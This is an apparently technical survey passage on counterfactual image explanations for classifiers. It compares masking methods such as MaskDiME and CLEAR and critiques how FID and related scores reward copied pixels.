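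Inpainting also removes old content whenever it adds new content. When a zebra becomes a sorrel, its stripes disappear and a brown coat appears. The label may change because of the missing stripes, the brown coat, or both. One could check this by filling the same region without guidance. If the probability of "sorrel" rises about as much, the features that guidance adds contribute little to the label change.

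The causal claim is weaker still when an attribution map chooses the region, because edits to arbitrary regions often flip the decision too. When Sobieski and colleagues paired images at random with brush-shaped masks covering 10–20% of the picture, RCSB flipped between 87.6% and 96.9% of decisions, depending on the pair of classes. An edit would probably succeed even if the attribution map highlighted the wrong region, so its success is not good evidence for their claim that the automatic procedure can locate the concepts responsible for the classifier's decision.

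They chose Integrated Gradients as the attribution method after comparing 11 methods on zebras and sorrels, because it gave the most balanced scores for realism, similarity, sparsity and flip rate. These scores were computed from the edited images, so they don't measure whether the map identified what the classifier had used either. If the classifier relied partly on the savannah behind a zebra but the map missed it, the counterfactual could not change the savannah, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the background was irrelevant.

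### Masks that move during generation

A region chosen in advance can also fit the edit poorly. When a face starts to smile, the changes may spread from the lips to the cheeks. MaskDiME, by Guo and colleagues, therefore recalculates the region at every denoising step.

MaskDiME first estimates the clean image in a single step and runs the classifier on it. It then calculates how strongly each pixel affects the classification loss and builds a mask from the pixels with the largest gradients. The mask covers 5% of the image for smiles and 10% for the other tasks, plus a small margin. The generator takes a guided step inside the mask, and MaskDiME replaces everything outside it with the same region of the query image, noised to the appropriate level.

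A second, smaller mask then determines the classifier's input. It contains the strongest quarter or half of the selected pixels, depending on the dataset, and everything outside it comes from the original photograph. Guo and colleagues introduced this mask because the classifier's gradient faded as the image approached the target class. Two other loss terms, which penalise differences from the original photograph, then dominated the update. Including more of the photograph in the classifier's input presumably keeps the gradient from fading so soon.

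Guo and colleagues tested the masks on smiles in CelebA. All the versions in the table used the same guidance scale.

| Version | FID | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | 15.94 | 100.0% |
| Fixed mask | 4.21 | 99.7% |
| Moving mask, same for both uses | 0.71 | 100.0% |
| Two moving masks | 0.71 | 100.0% |

Movement clearly improved realism in this test. The second mask did not improve FID further, but it improved a score for how quickly the classifier's output changes as edited pixels replace the original ones. Results may be worse for tasks with many classes. Guo and colleagues warn that gradients on ImageNet can be noisy and spatially inconsistent, which can misplace the mask.

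### Keeping the background when editing compressed codes

MaskDiME edits pixels directly, which takes a lot of computation. Latent methods save time by compressing the image with a variational autoencoder, editing the compressed code and decoding the result. But decoding slightly changes the whole image, much as reconstruction does in STEEX.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents ECED, a method that first selects the region to edit using a class activation map, a heat map computed from the classifier's internal features. ECED then tunes the decoder and the background's latent code separately for each image until the decoded background closely matches the original.

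During the edit, ECED sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the region. Luu and colleagues prove that this masked gradient points less than 90 degrees away from the full one, because their dot product is the sum of the squares of the remaining entries. A small enough step therefore still lowers the classification loss, as long as some gradient remains inside the region. The label may never flip, though, because the region may not contain enough to change it.

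Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use a simpler solution that needs no tuning for each image. After decoding, they paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the final mask:

$$x=R\odot x_{\text{decoded}}+(1-R)\odot x_q$$

CLEAR also recalculates its mask at every step. It uses Grad-CAM, a type of class activation map, to find the areas most associated with the target class. It selects the highest-scoring pixels (5% of the image for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet), then discards all but the largest connected patch and enlarges that patch slightly.

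The generator in CLEAR is a flow matching model. At each moment, it predicts a velocity $v$, the direction and speed at which the code should move to become the code of a realistic image. The classifier supplies a second direction, $u$, which leads towards the target class. Simply adding the two can produce excessive edits when they conflict. CLEAR splits $u$ into a part parallel to $v$ and a part at right angles to it. If the parallel part opposes $v$, CLEAR weakens it:

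$$\hat{u}=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(1,\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)\right)$$

CLEAR keeps 80% of the part of $u$ that opposes $v$ when the cosine of the angle between them is −0.1, 40% when it is −0.3, and none when it is −0.5 or below. When the two directions agree, $\beta$ is zero and $u$ doesn't change. CLEAR also caps the length of the classifier's contribution at the length of $v$.

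Zeng and colleagues tested this on smiles in CelebA-HQ, a dataset of high-quality face images. Full guidance gave an FID of 4.47 and a flip rate of 99.7%. Removing the opposing part completely gave 3.66 and 95.6%, and CLEAR gave 2.18 and 99.6%. These differences are surprisingly large given how mild the conflict usually was. Across five tasks, CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part on average. That would correspond to an angle of 93 to 95 degrees, so the two directions were probably almost at right angles in most conflicts.

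Conflicts between the classifier and the generator also became more frequent towards the end of generation, contrary to the expectation that the two would agree more as the target class emerged. The conflicts generally became weaker at the same time, which supports adjusting to the strength of each conflict instead of treating them all alike.

Omitting the final step, which pastes the original pixels back outside the mask, raised the FID from 2.18 to 3.52 and left small differences from the original in that region. With the paste, those differences are exactly zero. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the design and doesn't show that the mask separates relevant from irrelevant content. It also doesn't show that the edited and original pixels join smoothly.

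### Remembering earlier edits and naming concepts

A mask that moves between steps can erase earlier changes. If MaskDiME starts changing a cheek and the mask then moves to the lips, the next step replaces the cheek with the original image plus noise. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a running union of all the masks so far, and the underlying noisy image remains editable anywhere in that union. A second mask with soft edges, based only on the current step, controls which changes appear in the visible picture.

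FiRe also keeps the noise at one level instead of gradually removing it. At each iteration, it adjusts the noisy image, uses a separate network to predict the clean image in one step, and checks the classifier's output. The guidance weakens as the target probability approaches a chosen threshold, and the process stops once the probability reaches it. This helps prevent unnecessary changes from building up after the label flips.

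C-VCE, the method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, lets the user choose what changes and also limits where. It adds a layer to the diffusion network that predicts human-defined concepts, which the user can switch on or off during generation. This layer learns from noisy images along with the rest of the network, so C-VCE needs no separate classifier that can handle noise. However, its counterfactuals then explain the classifier inside C-VCE, so someone examining an existing driving classifier would need a different method. CoLa-DCE (2024) also guides counterfactuals with concepts, using latent diffusion and access to the classifier's gradients.

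### What the user loses when the classifier picks the region

A user who chooses the region can test a specific suspicion. Jacob and colleagues did this when they targeted buildings and found that coloured gleams on the facades affected the classifier's decision. A mask based on the classifier's gradients would probably have covered the traffic lights instead, and the effect would have been missed.

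Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes. Slightly altering a few pixels of an empty kerb may barely affect a driving classifier, even if a pedestrian standing there would make it output "stop". A gradient-based mask may therefore leave out the kerb. OCTET has a similar problem with inactive blobs, but its user can target one directly.

CLEAR keeps only the largest connected patch, which further restricts the changes it can show. In a street scene, a traffic light and the brake lights of the car ahead usually lie in separate parts of the image. A classifier might output "move forward" only if both change, but CLEAR's final image can normally show a change in only one of them.

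The size of an automatic mask is also a setting, so it is weak evidence of how much of the image matters to the classifier, although a viewer could easily mistake it for a finding. When Zeng and colleagues reduced CLEAR's initial selection for smiles from 5% to 3% of the image, the flip rate fell from 99.6% to 88.0%.

Automatic selection is still useful when the user doesn't know where to look or has thousands of images to examine. RCSB accepts masks from any source, so a user could first run it on the automatically selected region, then draw a mask over the rest of the object or the background to see whether changes there also flip the decision.

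## How realistic are the images, and what do the scores measure?

On portraits edited to flip a smile classifier, the published FID fell from 21.9 for STEEX in 2022 to 2.18 for CLEAR in 2026. This tenfold drop doesn't reflect realism alone, because STEEX redraws the whole photograph, while CLEAR copies most of it from the original. Most recent methods flip at least 95% of smile decisions, so flip rates hardly distinguish them any more. Papers instead rank methods by scores for realism and for closeness to the query image, but each of these scores misses some flaws.

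### How FID works

FID passes every image through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and records the network's internal features. It then summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features. With $r$ for the real images and $g$ for the generated ones,

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

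$\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 5 over the query images and 6 over the altered ones, and the standard deviations are equal, the distance is 1.

FID does not depend on which altered image belongs to which query. If a test set has as many smiling faces as serious ones, swapping each smiling face with a serious one leaves the set as a whole unchanged. FID is then zero and the flip rate is close to 100%, even though every "explanation" shows the wrong person.

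FID can also rise when the edits are flawless, because Jacob and colleagues compute it against the query images. If most of the streets in a test set have a red light and the method realistically turns every light green, the two sets of images differ and FID rises. Small objects barely affect the score. A traffic light ten pixels square fills less than 0.1% of a 512-by-256 image, so a badly drawn light could ruin an explanation and probably leave FID almost unchanged.

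### How much of STEEX's score comes from the edit

The table compares the FID of STEEX with that of its two predecessors. The last column gives the FID of STEEX's unedited reconstructions.

| Images and classifier | Progressive Exaggeration | DiVE | STEEX | STEEX, no edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, smile | 35.8 | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| CelebA, young | 53.4 | 33.8 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| CelebAMask-HQ, smile | 52.4 | 107.0 | 21.9 | 21.7 |
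| CelebAMask-HQ, young | 60.7 | 107.5 | 26.8 | 21.7 |
| BDD100k, move forward | 141.6 | no usable images | 58.8 | 56.3 |

The CelebA scores for Progressive Exaggeration and DiVE come from their original papers. STEEX leads by a wide margin in every comparison, and its advantage is visible in the images. On the larger portraits, Progressive Exaggeration added fine-grained artefacts and DiVE blurred the face. In street scenes, Progressive Exaggeration lost important details. FID is good at detecting failures this large.

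The last column suggests that STEEX's lead over the older methods probably comes more from its generator than from its choice of edits. Editing a smile raised the FID from 21.7 for the reconstruction to 21.9, and editing a driving scene raised it from 56.3 to 58.8. Nearly all of the measured distance between STEEX's images and real photographs was therefore present before the search for edits began. FID values do not strictly add up, since an edit could cancel some of the generator's error, but the pattern is clear. Jacob and colleagues treat the reconstruction scores as a rough upper limit on quality and recommend better pretrained networks to improve it.

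Edits for the youth classifier raised the FID more, by about 5 on the bigger portraits. This is plausible, because wrinkles and grey hair alter more of a face than a smile does. Some of the rise may also come from a real change in the mix of ages, which would raise the FID even if the images were just as realistic.

Jacob and colleagues also ran the search without its distance term, by setting $\lambda$ to zero.

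| Classifier | Distance term | FID | Identity preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smile | yes | 21.9 | 97.6% |
| Smile | no | 29.7 | 65.2% |
| Young | yes | 26.8 | 96.0% |
| Young | no | 45.7 | 37.0% |

A fixed mask is evidently not enough to keep the same person in the picture. STEEX without its distance term left every outline in place and changed only colour and texture, yet the face-recognition network could no longer recognise a third of the faces in the smile task and nearly two thirds in the other task. FID barely reflects this loss of identity. This version of STEEX scores 29.7, far better than Progressive Exaggeration's 52.4, although Progressive Exaggeration preserved identity in 79.8% of cases.

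### Scores for closeness to the query image

Three common scores compare each altered image with its own query, which FID cannot do.

LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and measures how far their features differ at each position, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It is less sensitive to slight noise than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. But it compares matching positions, so a method scores worse for moving a car even when the move is the explanation.

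A high LPIPS can be good or bad, depending on which images are compared. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski and colleagues used it to compare two RCSB counterfactuals of the same photograph, generated from different random noise, so a larger distance means more varied explanations. On zebras and sorrels, the distance rose from 0.067 to 0.129 as the editable area grew from 10% to 30% of the image.

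Face verification accuracy is the measure called identity preservation above. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and a pair passes if the cosine similarity of the two vectors exceeds 0.5. This test is lenient. In Zeng and colleagues' results for smiles, DiME's images have an average similarity of only 0.67 to their queries, yet 96.7% of them pass. ACE, RCSB, MaskDiME and CLEAR all score 100%, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them. It also has no equivalent for street images.

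The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is the average number of predicted attributes that differ between the query and the altered image. The predictions come from a network trained to recognise the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, such as blond hair or heavy make-up. For smiles on the larger portraits, STEEX averaged 5.27, compared with 7.41 for DiVE and 7.71 for Progressive Exaggeration. But STEEX's unedited reconstructions already averaged 3.72, so about 70% of its count came from reconstructing the face.

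A lower MNAC is not always better, although papers treat it that way. Jacob and colleagues include the target attribute in the count, so an edit that visibly adds a smile should score at least 1. Zeng and colleagues list an average of 0.84 for ECED on the age task. If they used the same definition, the attribute network detected no change, even in age, in at least 16% of ECED's faces.

A real smile also lifts the cheeks, so MNAC penalises changes that belong to a smile. Correlation difference is meant to correct for this by measuring whether attributes change together as they do in real faces, and again lower is better. The two measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders. For smiles, RCSB has the lowest MNAC, at 1.22, but a correlation difference of 3.22, while DiME changes more than twice as many attributes and has a correlation difference of 1.82.

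### COUT and the number of changed pixels

COUT, short for counterfactual transition, measures how quickly the classifier's output changes as pixels from the counterfactual replace those of the query. The pixels that changed most go in first. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the query image, $x^{(K)}$ the finished counterfactual and the images between them the intermediate stages. For each class $c$, COUT takes the average probability over all the stages:

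$$A_c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=0}^{K-1}\frac{M(c\mid x^{(m)})+M(c\mid x^{(m+1)})}{2},\qquad \mathrm{COUT}=A_{y}-A_{y_q}$$

Here $y$ is the target class and $y_q$ is the original one. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.1 for the query and 0.9 for the counterfactual, and $K$ is 4. If the target-class probabilities from query to counterfactual are 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, then COUT is 0.55. If they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, then COUT is −0.55. Both counterfactuals flip the decision equally well, but the first needs only a quarter of the replacement to do so, while the second needs almost all of it.

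COUT penalizes edits that spread small changes over the whole picture. It does not measure whether the few decisive pixels mean anything to a person, so an attack that changes a single pixel could score very well.

COUT also favours counterfactuals that go well past the decision boundary over those that stop soon after the label flips. With two classes, a counterfactual that ends at a target probability of 0.6 can't normally score above 0.2, even if one pixel causes the whole change in probability, while one that ends at 0.95 can reach 0.9. When Zeng and colleagues halved CLEAR's maximum guidance strength, COUT fell from 0.65 to 0.44, while FID and MNAC barely changed. Raising the strength by half improved COUT to 0.72 but worsened FID from 2.18 to 5.82.

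### Why copied pixels lower FID

A method that returns the query image unchanged scores zero on FID, LPIPS and MNAC, and 100% on face verification accuracy. It explains nothing, but only the flip rate and COUT measure that failure. An adversarial example scores almost as well on the first four metrics and also flips the decision.

Copying part of each image moves a method closer to this perfect score. In the single-feature example above, shifting every image by 1 gave a distance of 1. If half of the images stay unchanged, the average shift is 0.5, and the distance falls to about 0.25 because the formula squares the shift. Copying pixels within each image has much the same effect, since it keeps most of the image's features near their original values. This part of the score doesn't depend on how well the method has drawn the rest of the image.

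CLEAR's final step pastes original pixels back into the image without changing the edit, so any change in the scores comes from the pasted pixels. This step lowered the FID by 38%, while the flip rate stayed at 99.6%.

Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged pixels artificially improve the FID. Their paper, like several others, also reports sFID, which divides the images into groups and compares the altered images of one group with the originals of another. A copied background is therefore not compared with its own original, so it improves the score only as much as any real background would.

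Smaller groups make FID larger. Even two groups of untouched photographs would not score zero against each other, so the difference between an sFID of 17 and one of 20 is hard to interpret without knowing what untouched photographs would score.

The choice of region strongly affects both scores in RCSB's results on zebras and sorrels. Sobieski and colleagues used random brush-shaped regions in one test and the exact outline of the animal in another.

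| Editable region | FID | sFID | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random brush shapes, 10–20% of the image | 6.7 | 15.0 | 87.6% |
| Random brush shapes, 20–30% of the image | 7.8 | 15.8 | 92.2% |
| Outline of the animal | 32.8 | 41.5 | 98.9% |

Random regions score about five times better on FID. Sobieski and colleagues explain that a random region often contains neither the whole animal nor the pixels that matter most to the classifier. RCSB may then leave much of the region unchanged, which improves the score. But unlike turning a whole zebra into a horse, repainting an arbitrary strip of zebra and grass usually does not answer a question that someone might ask about the classifier.

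The outline test also used fewer images because it left out the largest animals, and smaller samples raise both scores. But it started with more of the original content inside the region, which should have lowered them. The gap is just as wide in sFID, so it doesn't come only from comparing copied pixels with their own source. Redrawing a complete animal is harder, and the results probably do look less like photographs.

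The position of the edited region affects FID even when its size is fixed. When Sobieski and colleagues used 11 different attribution maps to choose 20% of each image, the FID ranged from 7.5 to 15.2. The map with the worst FID, a plain gradient map, also had the highest flip rate and the highest COUT. A low FID may therefore mean that the map placed the edit where little needs to change. Comparing only the edited area with similar areas of real photographs would remove the advantage of copying the rest of the image, but not the advantage of choosing an easy area.

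### Reading the 2026 comparison

Zeng and colleagues give the fullest recent comparison for smiles. The table shows part of it, including only the better of ACE's two versions.

| Method | FID | sFID | MNAC | COUT | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEEX | 21.9 | – | 5.27 | – | – |
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 0.65 | 97.0% |
| ACE | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 95.0% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 98.9% |
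| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 99.4% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 99.6% |

The large drop in scores is between DiME and ACE. STEEX and DiME regenerate the entire image, while the four methods below them restore or preserve the pixels outside a limited area. STEEX's reconstructions score 21.7 without any edit, so no choice of edit could have brought its score close to those in the lower half of the table.

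FID falls by a factor of eight from DiME to CLEAR, but sFID falls only from 27.7 to 17.4. Splitting the images adds 9.6 to DiME's score and 15 to 17 to the scores of the four methods that keep original pixels. If the smaller groups were the only cause, the increase should be roughly the same for every method. The extra increase for those four methods is probably the advantage they had gained when their copied pixels were compared with the images they came from.

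The figures also come from different experiments. Zeng and colleagues say that they follow ACE's data splits, preprocessing and classifier settings, but they do not say which rows they computed themselves. The STEEX and DiVE rows exactly match the figures that Jacob and colleagues published in 2022, which came from 2,000 portraits. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 images to compare the speed of several methods, but they do not say how many they used for the quality scores. FID depends on sample size, so the STEEX row may not be strictly comparable, though a gap this wide would surely remain in a rerun.

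The ImageNet rows for ACE, LDCE, DVCE and RCSB are identical to those in Sobieski and colleagues' paper. Sobieski and colleagues took the ACE and LDCE figures from the paper that introduced LDCE, but reran DVCE themselves because they could not fully reproduce its evaluation.

Small differences at the bottom of the table deserve little weight. When Zeng and colleagues varied CLEAR's settings one at a time on this same task, its FID ranged from 2.12 to 5.82, a much wider spread than the gap of about 1 between CLEAR and ACE. The lowest FID came from a smaller editable area, with a flip rate of 88.0%, so a method can improve its FID by changing the classifier's prediction less often.

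The size of the editable area can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues compare CLEAR, which starts from 30% of the image, with the version of RCSB that edits 10%. Sobieski and colleagues also published RCSB results for 30%. The table gives the FID of all three.

| Pair of classes | RCSB, 10% | RCSB, 30% | CLEAR, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zebra and sorrel | 8.0 | 13.0 | 24.3 |
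| Cheetah and cougar | 17.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 23.0 | 41.1 | 26.7 |

RCSB wins all three comparisons with its smaller area but loses two with its larger one. The settings are still not fully matched, because CLEAR keeps only the largest connected patch of its 30% and the two versions of RCSB also use different guidance strengths.

### Scores on driving scenes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns faces and single animals. CLEAR's tests cover smiles, age and three pairs of ImageNet classes, and Zeng and colleagues list the narrow range of tasks as a limitation. Success on faces does not reliably predict success on harder images. DiME flipped 97.0% of smile decisions with an FID of 18.1, but it flipped no decisions on zebra and sorrel images, where its FID was 222.9.

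For street scenes, the main reference points are still STEEX's FIDs of 58.8 for its counterfactuals and 56.3 for its reconstructions. OCTET's reconstructions had a similar FID, 53.3, in the inversion test described earlier, though the two reconstruction figures may not come from the same images. With both methods, redrawing the street reduces realism so much that FID is little use for judging the edit.

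Zemni and colleagues compared OCTET with STEEX on FID and LPIPS at several flip rates. This is fairer than using a single rate, because any method with a distance penalty can produce closer images by flipping fewer decisions. STEEX's images were still further from their queries, even though OCTET's LPIPS score rises whenever it moves an object. The result is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if both methods kept the layout fixed.

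A region-constrained method would almost certainly achieve a far lower FID on street scenes, because it could leave most of the image unchanged. If it edited only a traffic light, more than 99.9% of the pixels would be copied from the original, and the FID would be close to zero regardless of how the light looked. FID on driving scenes is therefore least informative for region-constrained methods, even though they should score best.

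### The case for leaving these scores out

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) deliberately report no FID, LPIPS, face verification or pixel distance in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Their method, DiDAE, changes a large pretrained vision network's internal representation of an image along one direction, then generates the altered image from it. They tested it on six datasets, including faces, tissue samples and ImageNet photographs but no driving scenes.

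Their first reason is that scores such as FID evaluate a set of images, whereas a user looks at one explanation at a time. Their second is that scores for closeness reward "the wrong thing", because an edit that spreads many small changes over the picture scores well but tells the user nothing. A readable counterfactual changes one factor clearly, which requires a larger change.

The complaint about sets applies to FID and sFID, but not to LPIPS or face verification, which compare individual pairs. The complaint about closeness is stronger. It matches the behaviour of adversarial examples, and it has some support from Bender and colleagues, who found that DiME and ACE flipped most decisions on a hair-colour task through faint, low-contrast changes. ACE also has an excellent FID on smiles. COUT partly answers this complaint because it penalises scattered edits, but it has the weaknesses described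 above.

In place of these scores, Bender and colleagues mainly measure how much a classifier improves after training on the counterfactuals. They also measure how many factors change and whether a flip carries over to a second classifier. They acknowledge that these additional measures cannot detect a meaningless edit that fools every network involved. SCE, an earlier method from the same group, did better than DiDAE at producing flips that carry over on the hair-colour task, but many of its faces had mask-like patches and textures that no real face has.

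Bender and colleagues noticed this by looking at the images. They print every attempt by every method for 16 randomly drawn faces and treat this as part of the evaluation. Other researchers should do the same, because selected examples hide this kind of failure. But 16 faces are a small sample, and a realism score over several hundred images might have caught the same problem and shown how common it was. FID scores did reflect the artefacts of Progressive Exaggeration and the blur of DiVE.

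So the objection is a reason to stop ranking methods that redraw the image against methods that copy it, but the scores are still useful for other comparisons. Comparing a method's FID with that of its own unedited reconstructions, which Jacob and colleagues report, separates the damage done by the generator from that done by the edit. Closeness scores can also reveal a problem that Bender and colleagues described in words. When they edited ImageNet photographs of railway carriages along a direction associated with tracks, the result was often a recomposed scene instead of the same scene with rails added. LPIPS would have measured how much those images differed from the originals.

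## Does the explanation reflect the classifier or the image generator?

Every generated counterfactual image depends on two trained networks. The classifier's gradient sets the direction the codes move, and the generator determines how that movement changes the image. FID and the other scores for realism and closeness evaluate the resulting image, but they do not measure faithfulness, which is how well the visible change reflects what the classifier responds to.

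A picture can be realistic without being faithful. Suppose a smile classifier depends mostly on a watermark in the corner of the photograph and only slightly on the mouth. A generator that cannot draw watermarks can flip the decision only by drawing a very broad smile, so a viewer will conclude that the classifier recognises smiles. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes two altered portraits that illustrate what this viewer would miss. Both target the label "smiling" for a person who was not smiling. One has a different mouth, while the other has the same mouth and a more opaque watermark. The paper calls the second portrait a "false" counterfactual because the person still isn't smiling. But it is probably the more useful one for checking the classifier, because it hints at a "Clever Hans" strategy, in which a model gets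 the right answers from an irrelevant cue. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.)

A counterfactual image can also be faithful to the classifier without being realistic. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain scan with a visible tumour that a classifier missed. Changing the pixel values in a small patch was enough to make the classifier output "tumour". Even if the patch doesn't look like a tumour, it correctly shows that this change alters the classifier's output.

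Kelly and colleagues object that methods that use a generator explain "one black-box model using another". The user then can't easily tell whether a counterfactual image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the kinds of image the generator tends to produce, or a side effect of the search.

### Features the generator cannot draw

A search over a generator's codes can find only changes that the generator can produce. DiVE's reconstructions of driving scenes came out grey, so no search could have shown whether the classifier responded to traffic lights. That failure was obvious, but a generator that draws convincing streets may still be unable to change, say, the glare on the windscreen. If the classifier depended mainly on glare and slightly on brake lights, the search would change the brake lights, and the user would get a clear explanation that left out the main cause.

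The generator's own biases can also shape the explanation. Kelly and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of medical images before and after several methods edited them to change their labels. After editing by GANterfactual, a GAN-based method, the images were much more alike than the originals. The GAN had apparently learned one transformation and applied it to almost every image, so its edits explain little about why the classifier judged a particular image healthy. Kelly and colleagues add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse.

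### Testing on classifiers with known behaviour

One way to check for such problems is to explain a classifier whose behaviour is already known. Jacob and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict whether a person looks young, each on images with everything blacked out except the top, middle or bottom. They then used STEEX to explain each classifier's decisions on complete portraits. For the classifier trained on the top, the edits mainly changed hair colour. They changed wrinkles for the one trained on the middle, and facial hair and the neck for the one trained on the bottom.

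They also measured how far each category's style code moved on average over the validation images. The table lists the categories whose codes moved most and least compared with the other classifiers.

| Part left visible in training | Accuracy | Changed most | Changed least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 65 of 256 rows | 83% | hat, hair, background | necklace, eyes, lips |
| Central rectangle, 110 by 60 pixels | 87% | nose, glasses, eyes | necklace, neck, hat |
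| Bottom 56 rows | 86% | neck, necklace, clothing | eyes, eyebrows, glasses |

A classifier trained on whole portraits reached 89% accuracy. The counterfactuals showed that these classifiers had learned from different parts of the face, which accuracy alone would hardly have revealed.

The changes have to be compared between classifiers because each category's code has its own scale in the generator. In an invented example, the hair code moves by 6 for the "top" classifier and by 3 for the other two, while the lip code moves by 8 for the "top" classifier and by 12 for the others. These numbers don't show that the "top" classifier depends more on lips than on hair, because a change of 8 in the lip code might be barely visible. All three searches use the same generator, though, so changes in the same code can be compared across classifiers. The hair code moves twice as far for the "top" classifier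 as for the others, and the lip code only two thirds as far.

The results fit the parts of the face that each classifier was trained on, which is good evidence that the search responds to the classifier and does not just make the edits the generator tends to produce. However, the correct explanation for each classifier is less certain than it looks. Jacob and colleagues did not mask the portraits they explained, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a classifier trained only on foreheads and hair might still respond to texture lower down. The test was also fairly easy for the generator, which can draw hair, wrinkles and beards. A classifier that depended on a watermark would have tested whether STEEX misses features its generator cannot draw.

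Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, ran a test with a more precise answer. Each image in their Square dataset shows a square on a plain background, with four variables: the square's brightness, the background's brightness, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label should depend on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness correlates with it in the training data and covers more pixels, so the classifier learned to use the background.

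Bender and colleagues divided how often counterfactuals changed the background by how often the background actually dominated the classifier's response. The ratio was 104% for their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), compared with 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME. DiME therefore flipped some decisions without changing the feature that mattered most. All the experiments used the same implementation of a diffusion model, and SCE did change the background, so the other methods probably failed because of how they searched and not because the generator couldn't produce that change.

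### Features that change together

Some features nearly always occur together in the training images, and an edit to one may change the others too. In CelebA, for example, blond hair is correlated with heavy make-up and being female. In their 2026 paper on DiDAE, Bender and colleagues explain that moving an image's code straight across the boundary of a hair-colour classifier can change hair, make-up and apparent gender at once. The viewer can't tell whether the classifier uses all three features or the generator added two of the changes.

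Scores that Jacob and colleagues published for ten portraits suggest that STEEX also has this problem, though not for every task. Edits aimed at the smile classifier moved the youth classifier's score by at most 0.12 from its value for the reconstruction. Edits aimed at the youth classifier changed smile scores more, lowering one from 0.41 to 0.00 and raising another from 0.65 to 0.99. The mouth may have changed along with the skin, or the smile classifier may respond to wrinkles, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

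*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) proposes using a causal model of the images, which specifies which factors affect which others. Changing a factor in such a model changes its effects but not its causes. If age turns hair grey in the model, making a person older should make their hair greyer, but making their hair grey should not change their age. A generator then draws the altered faces, and averaging the classifier's responses gives the effect of the change. This is the right effect to measure, but someone has to supply a correct causal model of faces, and the generator must be able to follow it. The paper identifies the limitations of image generators as an obstacle.

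SCE takes a more practical approach. After finding one counterfactual, it blocks that change and searches again. For the blond-hair classifier, Bender and colleagues obtained one image with different hair colour and another with altered male or female features. The second image suggests that the classifier uses gender. But the 2026 paper acknowledges that blocking works only when features occupy separate parts of the image. SCE could not separate age from skin texture.

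DiDAE is also designed to separate overlapping features, by changing one component of a vision network's representation at a time. The components can come from labelled attributes or patterns found without labels. When ranking components by their effect on a classifier, Bender and colleagues count a flip only if the finished image changes the real classifier's output and measurably moves the intended component. This guards against cases where the decoder ignores the edit or draws something else.

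A single component can still combine several visible features. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways, one component was automatically labelled "tracks" and produced 40 verified flips. The images showed that it represented a central view down a receding track, which combines an object with a camera angle, rather than rails in general. Another component, labelled "bin", changed the body of the car. A person therefore needs to look at the images even for verified flips.

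A different remedy is to prevent certain features from changing. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a VAE to separate the classifier's internal features into causal factors, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which only accompany it. Their method, CECAS, penalises changes to the spurious factors during the search. This should make the edit easier to read, but Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may depend on those factors. With the watermark classifier, CECAS would penalise the edit that exposes the fault.

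They argue that changing a traffic sign's shape to turn "stop" into "go" is less informative than changing what the sign says. That is true for someone who wants to know what should affect the decision, but an engineer would also want to know that the classifier responds to the shape.

### Reconstructions that change the decision

The generator's reconstruction of an image can change the classifier's decision before the search starts. The STEEX procedure, as Jacob and colleagues describe it, does not check the reconstruction's label before searching. If the classifier already assigns the reconstruction to the target class, the search needs to change little, and the result still counts as a successful flip.

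This did not happen in the ten portraits above. Each has a smile score and a youth score, and 17 of these 20 scores changed by 0.08 or less under reconstruction. The other three changed more, but none crossed 0.5. Street scenes are harder to reconstruct, and the classifier gave about 9% of OCTET's reconstructions a different label from their query image.

Zemni and colleagues require an image to keep its label after reconstruction. The simplest way to enforce this is to classify every reconstruction before editing it and discard those whose label has changed. This takes little computation, but it leaves the discarded images unexplained. They are likely to include many borderline cases, because a small reconstruction error can change those labels most easily. These may be the cases an engineer most wants to understand.

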